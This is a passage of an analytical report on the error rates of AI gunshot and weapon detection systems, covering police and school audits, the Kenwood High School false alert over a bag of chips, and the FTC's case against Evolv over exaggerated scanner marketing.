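ShotSpotter alerts police only after a reviewer has judged the sound to be gunfire. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 of these alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police responded to all of them and recorded a likely gun crime in 4,556.

Of all the alerts, 9.1% led to a report of a likely gun crime, but 8,346 alerts had no recorded outcome. Among the 41,830 with a recorded outcome, the share was 10.9%. Even if every alert with a missing outcome had involved a gun crime, the share of all alerts would be only 26%. The investigators also included alerts that dispatchers had marked as duplicates, so several alerts could relate to the same shots.

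A recorded gun crime isn't exactly the same as confirmed gunfire. The investigators counted illegal gun possession, so police may sometimes have found a gun that nobody had just fired. They also counted every homicide, some of which may not have involved a gun. The count could also miss real gunfire, because police could not record a shooting if they arrived and found nothing.

SoundThinking's defence centres on that last problem. In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, the company argues that officers may find nothing because they arrived late, the shooter picked up the shell casings, or witnesses left. It considers the recording itself to be evidence of gunfire. It also says that Edgeworth Analytics found a false positive rate of 0.5% across all of SoundThinking's customers over four years.

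The company is right that an unconfirmed alert may be real. To see how much this matters, let q be the share of alerts that are real and e the chance that officers find evidence when an alert is real. If police never confirm a false alert, then

share confirmed = q × e

About 11% of alerts were confirmed. The share of alerts that are real, q, could be 99.5%, as SoundThinking claims, if officers find evidence of only 11% of real gunfire. If they find evidence of half of real gunfire, q is only 22%. The Chicago data cannot distinguish these possibilities because they contain only the product of q and the rate at which officers find evidence of real gunfire.

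SoundThinking's 0.5% figure doesn't settle the question either. The company does not explain in its reply how Edgeworth identified false alerts. If Edgeworth relied on police to report them, it would have missed most, because an officer who finds nothing usually can't tell whether there was a gunshot.

The Chicago inspector general's report also cites research from Washington, DC, in which residents called 911 about only 12.4% of gunfire incidents. The researchers used ShotSpotter data to count the gunfire, so some of the incidents that nobody reported may not have been gunfire. This weakens the figure as evidence that real shots often leave no other record, which would support the company.

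Investigators linked each of 1,056 alerts to at least one police stop. The stops involved 1,740 people, and officers recovered a gun in 152 of the 1,056 cases. In other reports, officers mentioned how often an area had ShotSpotter alerts rather than any particular alert. The inspector general concluded that the technology had changed how some officers perceived and treated people in those areas. False alerts could therefore affect how police treat people long after the response to each alert has ended.

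### New York's measure of accuracy

The New York City Comptroller's auditors found similar rates. In the eight months they sampled, police confirmed between 8% and 20% of ShotSpotter alerts as shootings. In June 2023, police confirmed 122 of 940 alerts, could not confirm 771, and classified 47 as unfounded, meaning they concluded there had been no shooting. The unfounded alerts alone were 5% of the total, ten times SoundThinking's average for all customers. One month in one city can't disprove that average, but it suggests that the number of false alerts depends on who counts them.

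The police objected that they classify an alert after a first investigation at the scene, and that later evidence may confirm a shooting. The auditors couldn't check this because the police don't track changes to an alert's classification. The opposite error is also possible, because a 911 call reporting a shooting could count as confirmation. A firework that fooled both a reviewer and a neighbour might then be recorded as a confirmed shooting. ShotSpotter also rejected the findings, and told Smart Cities Dive that the audit focused on the wrong metrics.

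ShotSpotter's contract with the city uses a different measure, with a target of 90%:

performance = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

In this formula, a false alert raises the score. The monthly figures for Manhattan in 2022 add up to 1,518 alerts, 156 confirmed shootings that the system did not detect, and 57 that the software or a reviewer wrongly dismissed. This gives a score of 88%. Another 1,518 ShotSpotter alerts, all of them false, would have raised the score to 93%.

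A fairer calculation would count only confirmed shootings throughout, but the auditors don't give a confirmation rate for Manhattan. If the rate was between 8% and 20%, as in the city's sampled months, between 121 and 304 of the alerts were confirmed shootings. ShotSpotter would then have alerted police to between 36% and 59% of Manhattan's confirmed outdoor shootings in the areas it covered. ShotSpotter performed worst in Manhattan, and by the first half of 2023 it met the contract's target everywhere.

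The count of 57 wrongly dismissed shootings is among the few public figures on how often a check rejects a real event. On the same assumption, these are between one in six and one in three of the confirmed shootings that the sensors picked up, whereas the worked example assumed that a reviewer dismisses only one real gun in 20. But the count includes sounds that the software dismissed automatically, so it doesn't measure how often the human reviewers were wrong.

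The auditors also measured how much time the review adds. In June 2023, an alert reached the police an average of 43 seconds after the sound, and the first officers arrived 3 minutes and 50 seconds after that. For 911 calls about outdoor shots, officers arrived 5 minutes and 28 seconds after the call. Officers responding to ShotSpotter therefore arrived 4 minutes and 33 seconds after the shot, 55 seconds sooner than if someone had called 911 immediately. Most people take some time to call, so the real advantage was probably larger. Nobody called 911 for 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings.

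A human review can therefore be quick enough to preserve much of a detector's head start. Removing the review would save at most 43 seconds, but police would then have to respond to the many sounds that reviewers now dismiss. Even with the review, officers spent 427 hours that month at the scenes of alerts they could not confirm or judged unfounded.

In February 2025, New York City Comptroller Brad Lander declined to register the renewal of the city's ShotSpotter contract. His office gave procedural reasons and said the audit had played no part in the decision (New York City Comptroller, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, 2025). It added that police had failed to confirm 7,262 alerts in the months the auditors reviewed.

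### What alert logs leave out

An alert log records only what the software flags, so it omits every weapon the software misses. Other evidence can reveal some missed gunfire, because a shooting often leaves a victim, a shell casing or a 911 call. But a gun that stays in a student's backpack all day usually leaves no trace. To estimate how many weapons a scanner misses, a school district would have to send testers through it at unannounced times with weapons in ordinary bags, which would also test the guards.

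Alert logs can't measure deterrence either. If students leave weapons at home because they know a scanner works, it will find nothing, and neither will a scanner that doesn't work. Researchers have to compare places with and without the technology, or the same place before and after installation. The Chicago Office of Inspector General cites two such studies of ShotSpotter. One found no significant reduction in crime in St. Louis after the city installed it, and the other found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests across 68 large metropolitan counties. Neither study tested whether a visible scanner at a school door would deter a student from bringing a weapon.

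Evidence about verification is also missing, but a better log could supply much of it. For each detection, including those that reviewers discard, it would need to record:

- the time, the camera or sensor, the software version, the score and the confidence threshold;
- the image, clip or recording that the reviewer saw;
- each reviewer's decision, when they opened the alert and when they decided, and whether they already knew someone else's answer;
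- who received the alert and any cancellation, and when they opened each message;
- what the dispatcher told officers, when they arrived, and whether they drew weapons, stopped anyone or injured anyone;
- what the object or sound turned out to be, and how anyone knows, with "unknown" as a separate answer from "false";
- whether a gun was real or a replica, and whether the person was allowed to carry it.

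The district would also need a list of weapons found in other ways. Staff could then check whether each one had passed a camera or scanner and whether a reviewer had dismissed an alert about it.

Keeping the images would conflict with some privacy rules. Sokolowski told WTOP News that every few days VOLT deletes the data it collects. This protects students, but if VOLT also deletes the clips its reviewers dismissed, nobody can check them later. A vendor could keep only the flagged clips, blur the faces and restrict who can see them.

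With such a log, a district could calculate how many false alerts its reviewers confirm and how long each review takes. It would still struggle to learn how many real guns they dismiss, because in the worked example only about one in 1,900 dismissed alerts shows a real gun. An auditor would have to re-examine roughly 5,600 randomly chosen dismissed alerts for a 95% chance of including even one. That may be more alerts than Baltimore County has received since 2023, so tests with staged guns would give an answer much sooner.

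## Case reports: false alerts, a missed gun and a cancelled alert

Alert totals can show how often a detector sends police to a school, but tracing how a single mistake reaches an officer requires reconstructing individual cases. The best documented is Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, where police held four students at gunpoint over a bag of chips, 17 minutes after safety staff had cancelled the alert. A state investigation, body camera footage and a lawsuit all cover that evening, so readers can check the accounts against each other. Less is public about the cases at Parkville High School (also in Baltimore County), Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida and Antioch High School in Nashville.

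### Kenwood High School, minute by minute

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside the school with three friends, waiting for a ride home from football practice. He had a bag of Doritos from his coach, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, which describes the students' legal complaint. Shortly before 7:04 p.m., Omnilert's software flagged something in his hand.

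Baltimore County Public Schools published a timeline eight days later, in a joint statement with the county police and a county councilman. The complaint adds the time of dispatch.

| Time | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert | District and police |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a member of the county police review the alert and cancel it | District and police; the students agree |
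| 7:17 | The principal contacts the school resource officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours | District and police; the students add that she sent a screenshot |
| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers | Students |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon | District and police |

Police sent officers 15 minutes after the alert was cancelled. The first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's message. During those minutes, the resource officer, the precinct or the dispatcher could have stopped the response by asking whether the alert was still active.

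At least six police cars arrived. The students say that officers, many with guns drawn, ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. PC Gamer reports that about three minutes passed before the officers spotted a blue Doritos bag in a bin and worked out what had happened.

According to the complaint, quoted in The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*, one officer told the students, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem". In WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, Frieda Winfield, the mother of one of the students, says she believes that staying put saved their lives. Allen's grandfather told The Baltimore Banner that Allen went into therapy and avoids the benches where police stopped him.

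Some news reports get the order of events wrong. CBS News, covering the lawsuit, places the cancellation after the officers had confirmed that there was no weapon, which would make Kenwood an ordinary false alert that nobody caught in time. The district's timeline puts the cancellation first, as does Public Justice (2025), a legal advocacy organization that has criticized how the officials treated Allen.

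The district also had trouble describing its own rules. The Baltimore Banner reported that week that a spokesperson initially said the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, then issued a clarification. School officials now say that administrators should work directly with the central security staff. If the spokesperson was unsure what the protocol required, a principal looking at an image of a possible gun on her phone could easily have been unsure too.

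### What the students allege

The four students sued in the county's circuit court on 17 November 2026. The defendants in *Allen v. Omnilert* are the company, Baltimore County, its Board of Education, and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert Litigation* by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students with two law firms. The claims include unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. No court has ruled on them.

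Omnilert has largely confirmed the allegation that its monitoring team reviewed and approved the image before anyone in the district saw it. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* (October 2025), the company said that the image sent to its personnel "closely resembled a gun" and was verified within seconds. Omnilert's reviewers therefore made the first human error at Kenwood, although the company may argue that their approval meant only that a gun was possible.

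The complaint gives the confidence score as 90%. A principal who saw that score beside a picture could easily mistake it for the probability that the picture showed a gun. According to the complaint, the three people who cancelled the alert recognized a bag of chips. If they saw the score, it evidently didn't persuade them.

Lon Engel, one of the students' lawyers, told WMAR-2 News that the principal had video and photos and "still overrides the cancellation", but the state inspector general found that she had missed the cancellation. She told investigators that she noticed it only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and hearing from police that they had cleared the grounds. It's unclear whether she tried to reach safety staff before or after she contacted the resource officer.

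The difference affects how to prevent another case. If the principal knew about the cancellation, the district needs a rule on who may override one, and if she didn't, it needs a notice that people can't miss. IBTimes UK reports that the complaint alleges she failed to acknowledge the cancellation, but that is consistent with both explanations.

She may also have expressed doubt. In her message to the resource officer, she wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarizes reporting by Ars Technica. The students allege that after the detention, the officer texted her that it had been a "bag of chips not a gun", with a laughing emoji, and that she replied, "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking". If these messages are genuine, she may have thought she was asking someone to take a look. The patrol officers,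 however, were responding to a report of a person with a weapon, so any doubt she had expressed to the resource officer was lost before it reached them. In Paul Taylor's simulator experiment, a report of a gun made officers much more likely to shoot a man holding a phone.

The police department had better information than its patrol officers. The police member who helped cancel the alert was a sergeant, according to IBTimes UK. Ten people in the department had received the alert, and Engel asks why none of them told the responding officers. The students also allege that those officers had the picture of Allen but didn't look at it before drawing their guns.

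The screenshot helps explain why the correction didn't reach everyone who saw the picture. The system sent the cancellation to everyone who had received the alert, but it couldn't reach people who later got the picture from a colleague. A screenshot also doesn't update when reviewers cancel an alert, so it still shows a possible gun.

Accounts of the search also differ. CBS News reports that police detained all four students and searched one, but the students say police searched all four. The principal's letter to families mentions a search of one individual. The Lawyers' Committee argues that being near someone flagged in an alert is no reason to detain a person, so the court may have to consider Allen's three friends separately from Allen.

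More than 99% of the district's alerts didn't require police. The complaint also describes these alerts as false positives, and The New Republic presents this as the inspector general's finding, but Matthews notes that some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education opened its investigation after several people complained that the system was ineffective and targeted disadvantaged students and students of colour. It sent its findings to the district in November 2025.

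The investigators explained how the principal could have missed the cancellation. She opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, then paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation arrived as another text. The investigators concluded that someone using a phone to zoom in on a student's hand could easily overlook it. The display therefore made the cancellation hardest to see for someone examining the evidence carefully.

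Matthews reports that they also found district procedures allowed staff to pass a cancelled alert to police as an active threat. Fifteen people had received this alert, and any of them could have done what the principal did. If every recipient is equally likely to miss a cancellation and call for officers, cutting the list from 15 people to three would reduce the risk of such a call by about four-fifths.

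The principal may not have learned what to do. UA.News reports that, according to the inspector general, she had received no Omnilert training. The Baltimore Banner reports a weaker finding, that investigators couldn't confirm the training officials described without attendance records. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the students accuse officials of using the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The district had a procedure and its reviewers followed it, but the district can't document who else knew about it.

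### Two accounts of what triggered the software

The investigators wrote that the software "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat". They attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip or pocket and held an "unidentified item" that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. According to Matthews, they also mentioned the object's reflective properties. An Omnilert spokesperson emphasized the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. When police showed Allen the picture, he said it looked like a bag of chips.

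Both explanations may be right, because the software scores the appearance of a region of the picture, and that region contained a hand, a shiny object and the light on them. Neither explanation shows which feature mattered most. Omnilert could find out by running the software on altered copies of the footage, with the bag darkened in one and the hand lowered in another.

Knowing whether the lighting or the hand position caused the alert would help other schools. The sun had set about 40 minutes before the alert. If the lighting was responsible, the district could improve the lights or treat evening alerts from that camera with more caution. If the hand position was enough, a student holding a phone at the hip could cause the same alert anywhere, at any time of day.

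More importantly for human review, the image contained enough information to correct the mistake. Omnilert's staff and the district's reviewers looked at the same event, but only the district's reviewers recognized the chips. They may have watched the clip for longer, known what students usually do on those benches, or been better at identifying the object. A company that approves images "within seconds" gives its staff little time to study a clip or consider its context.

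### The dispute over bias

The inspector general found no bias in the software because, according to The Baltimore Banner, it doesn't consider a person's race or gender and focuses only on moving objects. Lamont Davis, Allen's grandfather, rejects the finding. He told WMAR that he thinks the system would flag a Black person walking a dog on school grounds but not a white one. He also questions whether the principal would have called for police if the students had been white. Engel answered "Probably not" when WMAR asked him whether white students would have faced the same failures.

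Software can make more mistakes about one racial group than another even if it receives no information about race. In poor light, for example, a dark object might be harder to distinguish from a dark hand than from a pale one. The Kenwood accounts contain no evidence that this happened. To rule it out, investigators would need to compare how often the software wrongly flags students of different races on the same cameras at similar times. The district's thousands of stored alerts might provide enough cases, if it kept the images.

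The inspector general's finding concerns the software, not the decisions of the principal and the officers, so Davis's question about the principal remains open. Even with an unbiased detector, a person could see more danger in a picture of a Black teenager than in an otherwise identical picture of a white one. Researchers could test for this by showing reviewers images that differ only in the student's apparent race and comparing how often they confirm a gun.

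### Proposed remedies

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and train executive staff and police twice a year. The app would show everyone the alert in the same format. It's unclear whether "executive staff" includes principals, who most need to know what a cancellation means.

The district said the findings affirmed its own review and it would adopt the recommendations. It retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025, and school resource officers received a reminder of the evening procedures. Julian Jones, the councilman who signed the joint statement, had called for annual retraining. He added that the district and police had shown him examples in which Omnilert helped "prevent bad outcomes", but the statement doesn't describe them.

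These measures would make a repeat of the Kenwood incident less likely, but they mostly depend on people reading messages and remembering their training. None of the published recommendations requires police to check whether an alert is still active before they send officers. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law does propose this, with cancellations appearing automatically in the dispatch system, dispatchers verifying an alert's status, and responding officers being told when a call began with an AI alert. At Kenwood, such a check could have worked even after the principal had missed the text and the resource officer had called the precinct, but only if the caller or dispatcher connected the report with the alert. A call about "a person with a weapon" wouldn't necessarily mention Omnilert.

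The committee also wants the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. The objection is that reviewers sometimes dismiss real guns, and a principal who recognizes one shouldn't have to wait for permission to call 911. The rule would be safer if it applied only when the cancelled alert is the only evidence. A principal who sees a gun through the window, or hears about one from a student, has new information and should call immediately.

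The students are asking for damages and for a court order. The order would bar the county and its schools from using Omnilert's gun detection, or any comparable system, until they have adequate procedures to verify alerts, communicate cancellations and train staff. Deciding what counts as adequate would be difficult. The district already had a verification procedure that correctly rejected this alert in two minutes, so a court would also need to examine what happens after verification.

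To hold Omnilert liable, the students must prove a direct link between its product and their harm, even though school officials and police made decisions in between. The law professor Michele Gilman says in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) that those decisions "don't necessarily erase" the company's own negligence. Omnilert has apologized to the students and says "a canceled alert must stay canceled". It argues that human review worked, since the district's staff cancelled the alert and every recipient was told of the cancellation. This is true of the district's review, but Omnilert's own reviewers had already let the alert through.

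### Parkville High School, November 2025

Eighteen days after Kenwood, another Omnilert alert brought police to a Baltimore County school. *AI alert system that mistook student’s Doritos for a gun* (Gwilliam, 2025) reports that officers arrived at Parkville High School at about 5 p.m. on 7 November 2025 and moved students elsewhere while they searched the building. They found no weapon. The Baltimore Banner reports that staff had held a safety update meeting two days earlier.

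It is unclear why the checks didn't stop the Parkville alert. If staff followed the district's procedure, its reviewers looked at the image and validated a gun that wasn't there, although the same review had worked at Kenwood. Someone may instead have called police without waiting for the reviewers, or without seeing their answer, as at Kenwood. These possibilities call for different remedies, and telling them apart would require knowing when each decision was made.

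A mistaken validation wouldn't prove that the reviewers were careless, because even a fairly good check confirms some false alerts, as in the earlier worked example. Officers can make the resulting searches less dangerous by approaching knowing that the report may be wrong.

Both Baltimore County incidents happened after the school day ended, so at Kenwood the resource officer called the precinct instead of handling the report at the school. An officer on the premises could perhaps have walked over and seen the chips. Two cases are too few to show that evening alerts are generally more dangerous, but the district could check its own records.

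### Lawton Chiles Middle School, December 2025

At Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida, ZeroEyes' software mistook a student's clarinet for a gun, and the school went into lockdown. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* blames the AI system, but ZeroEyes promises that its staff review every alert first. An analyst must have confirmed the clarinet as a gun, unless the company broke its own rule.

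A clarinet is a long, dark tube with metal parts, and it could look like a rifle barrel in an enlarged still. Someone at the school would have had a better chance of recognizing it, because instruments are common there and the band's schedule is known. But under ZeroEyes' procedure, nobody at the school can correct the analyst before the company calls 911.

At Kenwood, the alert passed the vendor's reviewers, but the district's staff caught the error in two minutes. Lawton Chiles had no second review at that point. The cases suggest that local reviewers can catch mistakes that a vendor's staff let through, but they don't show how often this happens.

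The lockdown itself may have been a reasonable precaution, since locking the doors first and checking afterwards came out better in the earlier calculation. The school could lock the doors immediately and still prevent an armed response to a musical instrument if it had a minute to look at the picture before the company called 911.

### Antioch High School, January 2025

Omnilert's software issued no alert when a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria at Antioch High School in Nashville. The student killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then shot himself. Metropolitan Nashville Public Schools had approved a $1 million contract in 2023 to install the software on its cameras.

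According to Futurism, Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the gun was out of the camera's view because of where it and the shooter were positioned, and that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized by the system". The district gave the same explanation. A spokesperson said the system works, but not "in every instance, in every spot".

In May 2026, Antonyous Henin, a student whose arm was grazed by a bullet, sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. He alleges that Omnilert knew or should have known that camera placement, distance, angle and lighting could prevent a detection, according to NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company*. He also alleges that Omnilert didn't adequately disclose these limits. No court has ruled on these claims. Even if the gun was out of view, as Omnilert says, the company could still have failed to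 explain how often that might happen.

One account conflicts with the company's. Max Schachter, the school safety campaigner quoted earlier, writes that the camera "had 4 seconds". If he means the gun was visible for that long, the software missed it, and a better detector might have raised an alert. If Fraser is right, the school needed another camera or a way to find the gun before the student took it out. An entrance scanner might have found it in a bag, but only if the student used a door with a scanner and a guard searched the bag properly.

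Reviewers see only what the software flags, so on either account, having more or fewer of them would have made no difference. The shooting therefore neither supports sending officers without verification nor shows that verification works. It would also be wrong to blame the company's reviewers for missing a gun they never saw.

Antioch may still influence how reviewers treat doubtful images. Omnilert now faces one lawsuit over a missed gun and another over a bag of chips that it flagged as a gun. A company that expects to pay more for a missed gun than for a false alert has a reason to forward anything ambiguous and leave the decision to the school. Omnilert already prefers to forward doubtful images. Doing so wouldn't have helped at Antioch if the gun was out of view, and it adds to the false alerts that schools must catch.

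### Which link failed

In the table, "unclear" means that public accounts don't establish what happened at that step.

| Case | Detector | Vendor review | Agency review | Cancellation | Dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenwood | **Failed**: flagged a bag of chips | **Failed**: forwarded the image | Worked: rejected it within about two minutes | **Failed**: sent, but the principal missed it | **Failed**: police sent officers on a cancelled alert |
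| Parkville | **Failed**: flagged a weapon that officers didn't find | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Police searched the building; what they had heard is unclear |
| Lawton Chiles | **Failed**: flagged a clarinet | **Failed**: an analyst confirmed it, by the company's stated procedure | None before notification | None in time to prevent the lockdown | Under the procedure, follows the analyst's confirmation |
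| Antioch | **Failed**: no alert; the company says the gun was out of view | Nothing to review | Nothing to review | Nothing to cancel | No AI alert to act on |

The table can't show which link fails most often, because it draws on news reports, and alerts that reviewers handle correctly rarely become news. It therefore includes cancellations that failed and almost none that worked, even though staff in Baltimore County have cancelled or dismissed nearly all of the thousands of alerts they have received.

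Even the alerts that reach police are mostly not made public. If the district has received 3,000 alerts and reported just under 1% of them to the police, it has made nearly 30 calls. Parkville may be one of them. The others could involve real guns, toys or more false alarms, and each would change the assessment of how well the reviewers perform.

The amount of detail about Kenwood is also misleading. It exists because officers pointed guns at children who had done nothing wrong, and lawyers and investigators then obtained records. If the principal had missed the cancellation but the resource officer had asked about it, the same failures would have led to a short phone call and no public account. Schools could learn from such near misses if they recorded every attempt to act on a cancelled alert, including those that someone stopped in time.

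No reviewer dismissed a real gun in any of these four cases. Such mistakes seldom become known unless someone fires the gun, so their absence from the news is poor evidence that they are rare.

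## Product tests, marketing claims and the pressure to sell

A school could plan for mistakes like those at Kenwood and Lawton Chiles if it knew, before buying a detector, how often it misses weapons and how often it flags harmless objects. Vendors rarely publish either rate. A federal case against Evolv, which makes entrance scanners, and a shooting survivor's lawsuit against Omnilert have revealed some of what the two companies knew and what they told buyers.

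### The federal case against Evolv

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, filed a complaint against Evolv in November 2024, along with a settlement the company had already signed. By then, more than 800 schools in 40 states had Evolv's Express scanners, and school systems made up half of its business. The table compares the claims the FTC challenged with its allegations. The details about the officer's gun and the lunchbox come from Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*.

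| Evolv's claim, according to the FTC | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| Express detects all weapons | It missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing, and an off-duty police officer's gun |
| It ignores harmless items, so people can leave them in pockets and bags | It flagged laptops, binders, water bottles and a lunchbox |
| It produces fewer false alarms than metal detectors | At a higher sensitivity, one school had a false alarm rate of 50% |
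| It cuts labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors | Evolv told schools that a more sensitive setting might require extra staff |
| An independent third party validated it | Evolv helped design the test and had negative findings removed from the report |

Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and because it settled, no court has tested them.

Laptops cause trouble because of how the scanner works. FTC commissioner Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, writes that Express uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects. Yaron Dori, a communications lawyer, quotes the complaint, which calls the label "weapons detection" "solely a marketing distinction" because the scanners detect only metal. If so, the software has to infer from the size and shape of a piece of metal whether it is a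 weapon, and a laptop or a ring binder contains a lot of metal.

A seven-inch knife got into Proctor High School in Utica, New York, in October 2022. Louisville Public Media (2023) reported that the injured student, Ehni Ler Htoo, sued about a year later. He alleges that Evolv promised in its marketing to find "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", according to City & State (2024). Evolv did not comment when City & State asked what the company's system can detect.

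After the stabbing, school officials raised the scanners' sensitivity. Gizmodo reports that this doubled the false alarm rate to 50%. If the rate is a share of students scanned, a school with 1,000 students would go from 250 needless searches each morning to 500. At 30 seconds each, the extra searches would take about two hours of guards' time.

Because customers choose the sensitivity setting, a company could truthfully advertise a high detection rate measured at one setting and a low false alarm rate measured at another, although no customer would get both. IPVM puts Evolv's false alarm rate at anywhere from 5% to 60%. A school needs to see both rates measured at the same setting, preferably the one it intends to use.

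In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to find more knives. The company warned that the scanners would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand. The FTC said these steps make the system more like a metal detector, which is cheaper. The warning was useful, but it came after some schools had signed contracts, generally for several years.

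The staff who run the scanners can cost far more than the scanners themselves. The Granite School District in Utah pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for security staff, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. Over four years, staff would account for nearly four-fifths of the total. These figures don't show whether Evolv's claim of a 70% saving is true, because they don't include the cost of staffing ordinary metal detectors. But Granite called staffing its "biggest pain point", and students there have to put their Chromebooks on a conveyor. In neighbouring Salt Lake City, the school board stopped paying for the staff, and the one high school that kept the scanners now runs them with its existing employees.

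### The test that Evolv called independent

In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, based at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's Express scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. Evolv released a 25-page report in 2022 in which the scanner did relatively well. A 52-page version, which the company withheld, was less favorable, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*. The scanner detected most guns but missed two micro-compact handguns on two passes and detected only 58% of knives.

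MyJoyOnline's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* cites a BBC investigation that found the scanner missed 42% of large knives in 24 walk-throughs. This is probably the same test, since ten misses in 24 attempts would give both percentages. With only 24 attempts, the true miss rate for those knives could plausibly be between about 25% and 60%. Even a 25% miss rate would contradict a promise to detect all weapons. The testers said that Evolv should inform potential clients.

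Evolv described the testers as "a trusted, fully independent third party". According to Ferguson's summary of the complaint, the company did not disclose that it had helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored luncheons at the center's conferences. A vendor can reasonably help with a test, for example by setting up its equipment correctly, but its influence over which results buyers see is a problem because buyers can't correct for results left out of the report.

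The university mistakenly released the longer report to IPVM in response to a public records request, and IPVM published it in autumn 2022. When NBC Chicago later asked for a copy, the university refused.

Utica's school board bought scanners for 13 schools in March 2022, several months after the test. It's unclear when Evolv received the results or whether they would have changed the board's mind. Testers had measured a miss rate for large knives before the stabbing, but the published report gave buyers a better impression of the scanner than the full results did. This suggests a different problem from releasing a product before anyone knows its error rates.

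### What the order changed

A federal judge approved the settlement on 5 December 2024. The terms, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), cover ten kinds of claim, including those about weapons detection, false alarm rates, labour costs and test results. Evolv may make these claims only if they aren't misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. This means objective tests or research by qualified people, using methods that professionals in the field accept. NBC Chicago incorrectly describes the terms as a ban on such claims.

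The order doesn't require Evolv to publish that evidence. The company must keep its advertisements and customer complaints and give them to the FTC on request. It can comply with the order by advertising less, and doesn't have to tell schools how many knives the scanner misses.

The order also let some schools cancel their contracts within 60 days of receiving a notice. To qualify, a school or district had to have signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023. The order excluded those that had bought 15 or more scanners, had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, or had added scanners more than 45 days after first using them at a school. If Utica signed when its board made the purchase, it probably signed a few weeks too early to qualify.

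The exclusion for pilot programs assumes that a school that tried the product knew what it was getting. A month of use would show how often laptops trigger the scanner, but a school would learn almost nothing about how often it misses knives unless it also sent testers through carrying them.

Blad reports figures from Evolv showing that only five of the 65 districts that could cancel did so. The others may have been satisfied with the scanners, but they may also have wanted to avoid replacing them in the middle of a school year. Hunterbrook Media's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* quotes a school safety director who said, "This is about saving kids." Hunterbrook's affiliated investment fund held Evolv shares when the article came out.

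Schools that cancelled owed nothing further but got no refund. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC cannot recover money under the part of the law it used here. Ferguson thought even the right to cancel was at "the very edge" of the agency's authority, but he supported it because it applied only to future payments. Holyoak, in *Concurring Dissenting Statement Regarding Evolv*, objected that the right to cancel "rewrites existing contracts". Evolv's penalty for any misleading claims was mainly some bad publicity and the loss of five contracts.

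Evolv says it settled to focus on its mission, and that the FTC examined only past marketing and "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products. The legal charges did concern advertising, and the order lets Evolv keep selling Express. But the FTC's case was that the scanner performed worse than advertised. Ferguson criticized how well Express works, saying in his summary that it failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings.

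Evolv also says it has consistently encouraged customers to test the technology themselves. That is good advice, but few schools can hide guns and knives on dozens of testers. Most have to rely on tests like the one in Columbus, so it mattered that Evolv withheld the full results.

### What Omnilert told buyers

Antonyous Henin's complaint over the Antioch shooting, filed on 1 May 2026, quotes several of Omnilert's marketing claims, including the promise to detect guns "before a shot is fired". The company's website also promised to "turn passive cameras into life-saving tools", according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. The complaint quotes the phrase "unparalleled reliability" and, Futurism reports, a claim that visual gun detection "could have mitigated or prevented tragedy" at the high school in Parkland, Florida.

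Henin alleges that after the shooting, Omnilert removed the words "unparalleled reliability", "reliably" and "saves lives" from its website and added a warning that the system could produce "false alerts" and needed human verification to reduce them. If he is right, a school that relied on the earlier website might not have realized that it needed reviewers. His lawyer, Bishoy Fam, says in NewsChannel 5's *Antioch High shooting survivor sues AI gun detection companies* that Omnilert sold the system "with no warning that it might fail".

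Omnilert may have explained its system's limits to Nashville's school officials outside its website, in meetings or in the contract. If it did, the claim that it gave no warning is much weaker, even if the advertising was exaggerated.

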